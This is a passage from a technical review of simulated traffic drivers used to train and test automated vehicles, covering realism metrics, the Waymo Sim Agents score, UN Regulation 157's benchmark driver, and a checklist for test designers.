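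When every simulated driver in a group had the group's average parameters, the vehicles' mean speeds varied only 81% as much as in the recordings. Giving each vehicle all ten parameters of one randomly chosen real driver raised this to 92%, which makes it a better way to simulate varied traffic, even though it predicted individual vehicles' speeds and accelerations less accurately.

### Training a controller and testing one are different uses

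In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual measures of realism identify the best simulated drivers for training an automated vehicle. They built eight kinds of motorway driver. Three combined MOBIL with a car-following formula, three were neural networks trained on highD, and two accelerated and swerved at random. The table shows six of them. "Mismatch" is the average difference from highD in the distributions of speed, acceleration, headway and speed relative to the vehicle ahead.

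| Simulated drivers | Crash rate | Mismatch with highD |
|---|---|---|
| MOBIL with the Gipps formula | 0% | 0.23 |
| MOBIL with the Intelligent Driver Model | 0.06% | 0.31 |
| Simple neural network | 63% | 0.03 |
| Neural network with attention | 45% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wider swerving | 98% | 0.06 |

By this measure, vehicles that move at random and nearly always crash score as more realistic than MOBIL drivers. The measure compares each quantity separately, so it can fail to capture whether a driver brakes when the gap is short. The models ranked differently on other measures.

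Jiang and colleagues then trained a controller by trial and error in each kind of traffic and tested each controller in all eight kinds, using versions of the traffic fitted to separate recordings. No measure of realism reliably identified the best training traffic. Selecting by the mismatch in the table gave the best option on the motorway, the simple neural network, but the worst option in a second experiment, in which a robot took objects from a person's hand. With another measure, changing the size of the network used to summarise the trajectories changed the selection from the best motorway traffic to nearly the worst.

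Controllers sometimes did better when they were trained with different drivers from those in the test. Among drivers based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a controller trained with that model earned less reward than controllers trained with five of the other kinds. Training with the two random kinds worked poorly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training in difficult traffic makes a controller more robust, as long as the difficulty has some structure.

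Simulated drivers that are useful for training may still be too unrealistic for testing. Training succeeds if the controller learns to drive well, even in traffic far more dangerous than any real road. Testing requires drivers who make the right kinds of mistakes and, if the test is meant to measure a crash rate, make them at the right frequency. A controller trained among drivers who crash 63% of the time may learn to keep its distance, but a crash rate measured among those drivers would be meaningless.

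The study's own final tests are limited because all the drivers in them were simulated too. The overall scores gave equal weight to all eight kinds of driver, including the random ones. A controller that did well on average had therefore learned to handle a mix of drivers not found on any real road.

### What the Sim Agents score measures

Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge is a standard test for traffic models that learn to imitate recordings. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic, and simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring program compares ten features of the simulated traffic with the recording, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and running red lights. For example, if a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same narrow range as the recorded speed, speed scores about 0.25. The realism score is a weighted average of the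 feature scores.

Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists results up to July. The best model, SMART-R1, scored 0.7855, compared with 0.3985 for vehicles that keep their speed and direction and 0.8330 for the recorded driving. By this measure, the best learned drivers score close to recorded human driving.

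However, the score partly rewards simulated drivers for reproducing errors in the data. Collisions and leaving the road account for half of the score, according to Cornelisse in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. In a sample of 5,000 scenarios, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, almost certainly because of labelling errors. When Cornelisse removed these events from the human trajectories, they scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

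The score also does not reflect how often or when a simulated driver collides within an eight-second run. Cornelisse found that adding one collision to each of the 32 runs cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed it.

Simulated drivers with high realism scores can still be unsafe. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, found collisions in about 15% of scenes simulated by three leading models, compared with 5.2% of recorded scenes. If most recorded collisions are labelling errors, the real gap is wider. Adding a program that steers the drivers away from abnormal actions cut the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8% for one model, but also lowered its realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and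 a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that its highest-scoring model collided more often than its rivals and completed fewer trips.

The realism score is also insensitive to rare mistakes. The test set has only about 45,000 scenarios, so simulated drivers who make a one-in-a-million error ten times too often would score almost the same as drivers who never make it. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains its drivers with the realism score as the reward, so a high score would be weak evidence of realism in anything the score doesn't measure.

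### What the driver could see

Wang and colleagues trace some of the abnormal behaviour to the way Waymo collects its data. A driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors cannot detect. The recording then shows a car stopping for no apparent reason, and a model trained on it learns to do the same.

A model may also make the opposite error and react to a vehicle that the human driver could not see. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this at urban intersections. At each step, the program works out which vehicles are hidden from the driver behind others, and the neural network ignores them. Several smaller networks learn different styles of interaction. A final stage of training brings the simulated movements closer to realistic values of five quantities: the time to collision and the relative speed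 at the start and end of the driver's speed adjustment, and the length of that adjustment.

Hu and colleagues tested the visibility step on encounters in which something blocked part of the driver's view. They measured the difference between simulated and real distributions on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Hiding the unseen vehicles from the simulated driver cut the difference from 0.646 to 0.317 for the length of the adjustment, and from 0.202 to 0.127 for the final relative speed. The match for the initial relative speed became very slightly worse.

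Across all interacting vehicles, the differences were 40% to 87% smaller with the complete model than with SMART, an established learned model. The two models' average position errors were almost the same, at 0.57 m and 0.59 m, so position error again did not reveal a large difference in how drivers interacted. But the comparison favours the complete model, because it was trained on the same five quantities that Hu and colleagues used for scoring, and their version of SMART had only placeholder map data.

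The idea would also apply to lane changes, where a van can hide the follower from the lane changer. But it doesn't account for drivers who miss a car in plain view because they don't look. The simulated driver also ignores a vehicle as soon as it disappears from view, whereas a real driver who has just seen a car pass behind a van expects it to come out on the other side.

### Realism on average, or a named cause

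Learned models reproduce the variety of ordinary driving well, including habits that no modeller thought to write down. This makes them useful for testing whether an automated vehicle copes with a normal busy road. But when a driver simulated by a learned model pulls out in front of the test vehicle, the tester usually cannot tell whether the cause was a misjudged speed, an expectation that the other car would yield, or a fault in the training data.

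An interpretable model gives each mistake a cause that the tester can change. In de Roodt's model, for example, a follower brakes late because it extrapolates the lane changer's current movement. The tester can rerun the encounter with a follower that anticipates the lane change and see whether the danger disappears. The tester can also ask how often real drivers make that mistake, which is needed to estimate a crash rate.

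A cause identified in a model explains why the simulated driver behaved as it did, but not necessarily why a human would. The simulated drivers that collided in Khakpour and colleagues' study each had ten meaningful parameters, yet they crashed because of the shape of a penalty. Similarly, a low λ in EvoQRE could represent several different human failings.

The two approaches can work together, as Hu and colleagues' visibility step shows. Their model is a neural network, but a tester can switch off the step that hides vehicles and run the same encounter again. If the simulated driver then waits, the blocked view explains the mistake. Lu and colleagues give their learned drivers separate controls for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, but this lowers the realism score to 0.7145. Such controls also need checking, because in an early version the one meant to make drivers prefer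 lower speeds brought 76% of the vehicles almost to a stop.

### What a pass means

UN Regulation No. 157 is a legal standard that uses a driver model. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving within a motorway lane. According to the text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the system must in some situations reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. When another car cuts in, the system must also avoid a collision if that car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car holds a steady lower speed, and enough distance remains.

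An annex describes the competent driver as a short calculation. The driver notices a car cutting in once it is 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds. If the gap is closing at 6 m/s, it shrinks by about 7 metres before the driver starts braking. If this driver would have avoided the crash, the automated car should avoid it too. The current text adds a second model, in which the driver can brake gently before the situation becomes an emergency.

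The two models cover three situations: a car cutting in, a car ahead moving out of the lane to reveal a slower one, and a car ahead braking. In all three, another driver creates the danger and the automated car responds.

Even for these situations, the models may not match good human drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied both models to 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in three cases where they had not. An automated car could crash in the same three cases and still meet that benchmark. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the sample includes only drivers who avoided a crash.

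A standard for discretionary lane changes is harder to write because the automated car initiates the manoeuvre. It could avoid every crash of this kind by staying behind the truck, so whether a crash was preventable doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. The standard would have to specify how much risk is acceptable for a given amount of progress, which depends on payoffs as well as competence.

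It would also have to specify what the automated car may expect of the follower. In the example from the first section, the follower closes at 6 m/s. If it reacts within one second and then brakes at 3 m/s², a 12-metre gap is just enough to avoid contact. If it takes two seconds to react, the gap must be 18 metres. The MOBIL rule required about 56 metres in the same scene. A rule could use any of these figures, and the right choice depends on how often real followers are slow, distracted or unwilling to yield.

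The drafting record on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* page lists separate 2021 proposals for lane changes and a paper in which industry associations raise concerns about the proposed performance model. Rules for lane changes can set minimum gaps and limit how hard other drivers have to brake, but they are not a model of how a competent driver decides whether to change lanes.

Passing a test of this kind means the car handled certain emergencies at least as well as a specified driver. Passing a simulation with background traffic means it drove safely among those particular simulated drivers, but neither result measures its crash rate on real roads.

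### Checks for a test designer

1. Score the model on new drivers, and preferably on a new road, using only information that the simulator will have. Don't give it the recorded destination, arrival time or top speed.
2. Compare the scores with the base rate.
3. Vary every parameter across its plausible range. If the fit hardly changes but the crash rate does, report a range of crash rates.
4. Run conflicts tighter than those in the recordings and examine each collision. Look for a mistake that a person could make, such as misjudging a speed, and rule out causes such as a penalty that is too weak.
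5. Compare the spread of behaviour as well as the average, especially short gaps, hard braking and the moment when followers begin to react.
6. Put a simulated human driver in the test vehicle's place. If that driver crashes far more often than real people do, the traffic is too dangerous for estimating a crash rate.
7. Change how the test vehicle behaves and check the simulated reactions against real people in a driving simulator. Scarì and colleagues suggest recording drivers' workload and sense of safety as well as who goes first, with encounters between two human drivers as the baseline.
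8. Repeat the test with unrelated traffic models. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does this by running five driving programs in four kinds of traffic. A ranking that changes with the traffic is not yet a finding about the vehicles.
9. Report the number of independent runs. After 1,000 ordinary runs without a crash, a true rate of 0.3% per run is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level, even if the simulated drivers are perfectly realistic.
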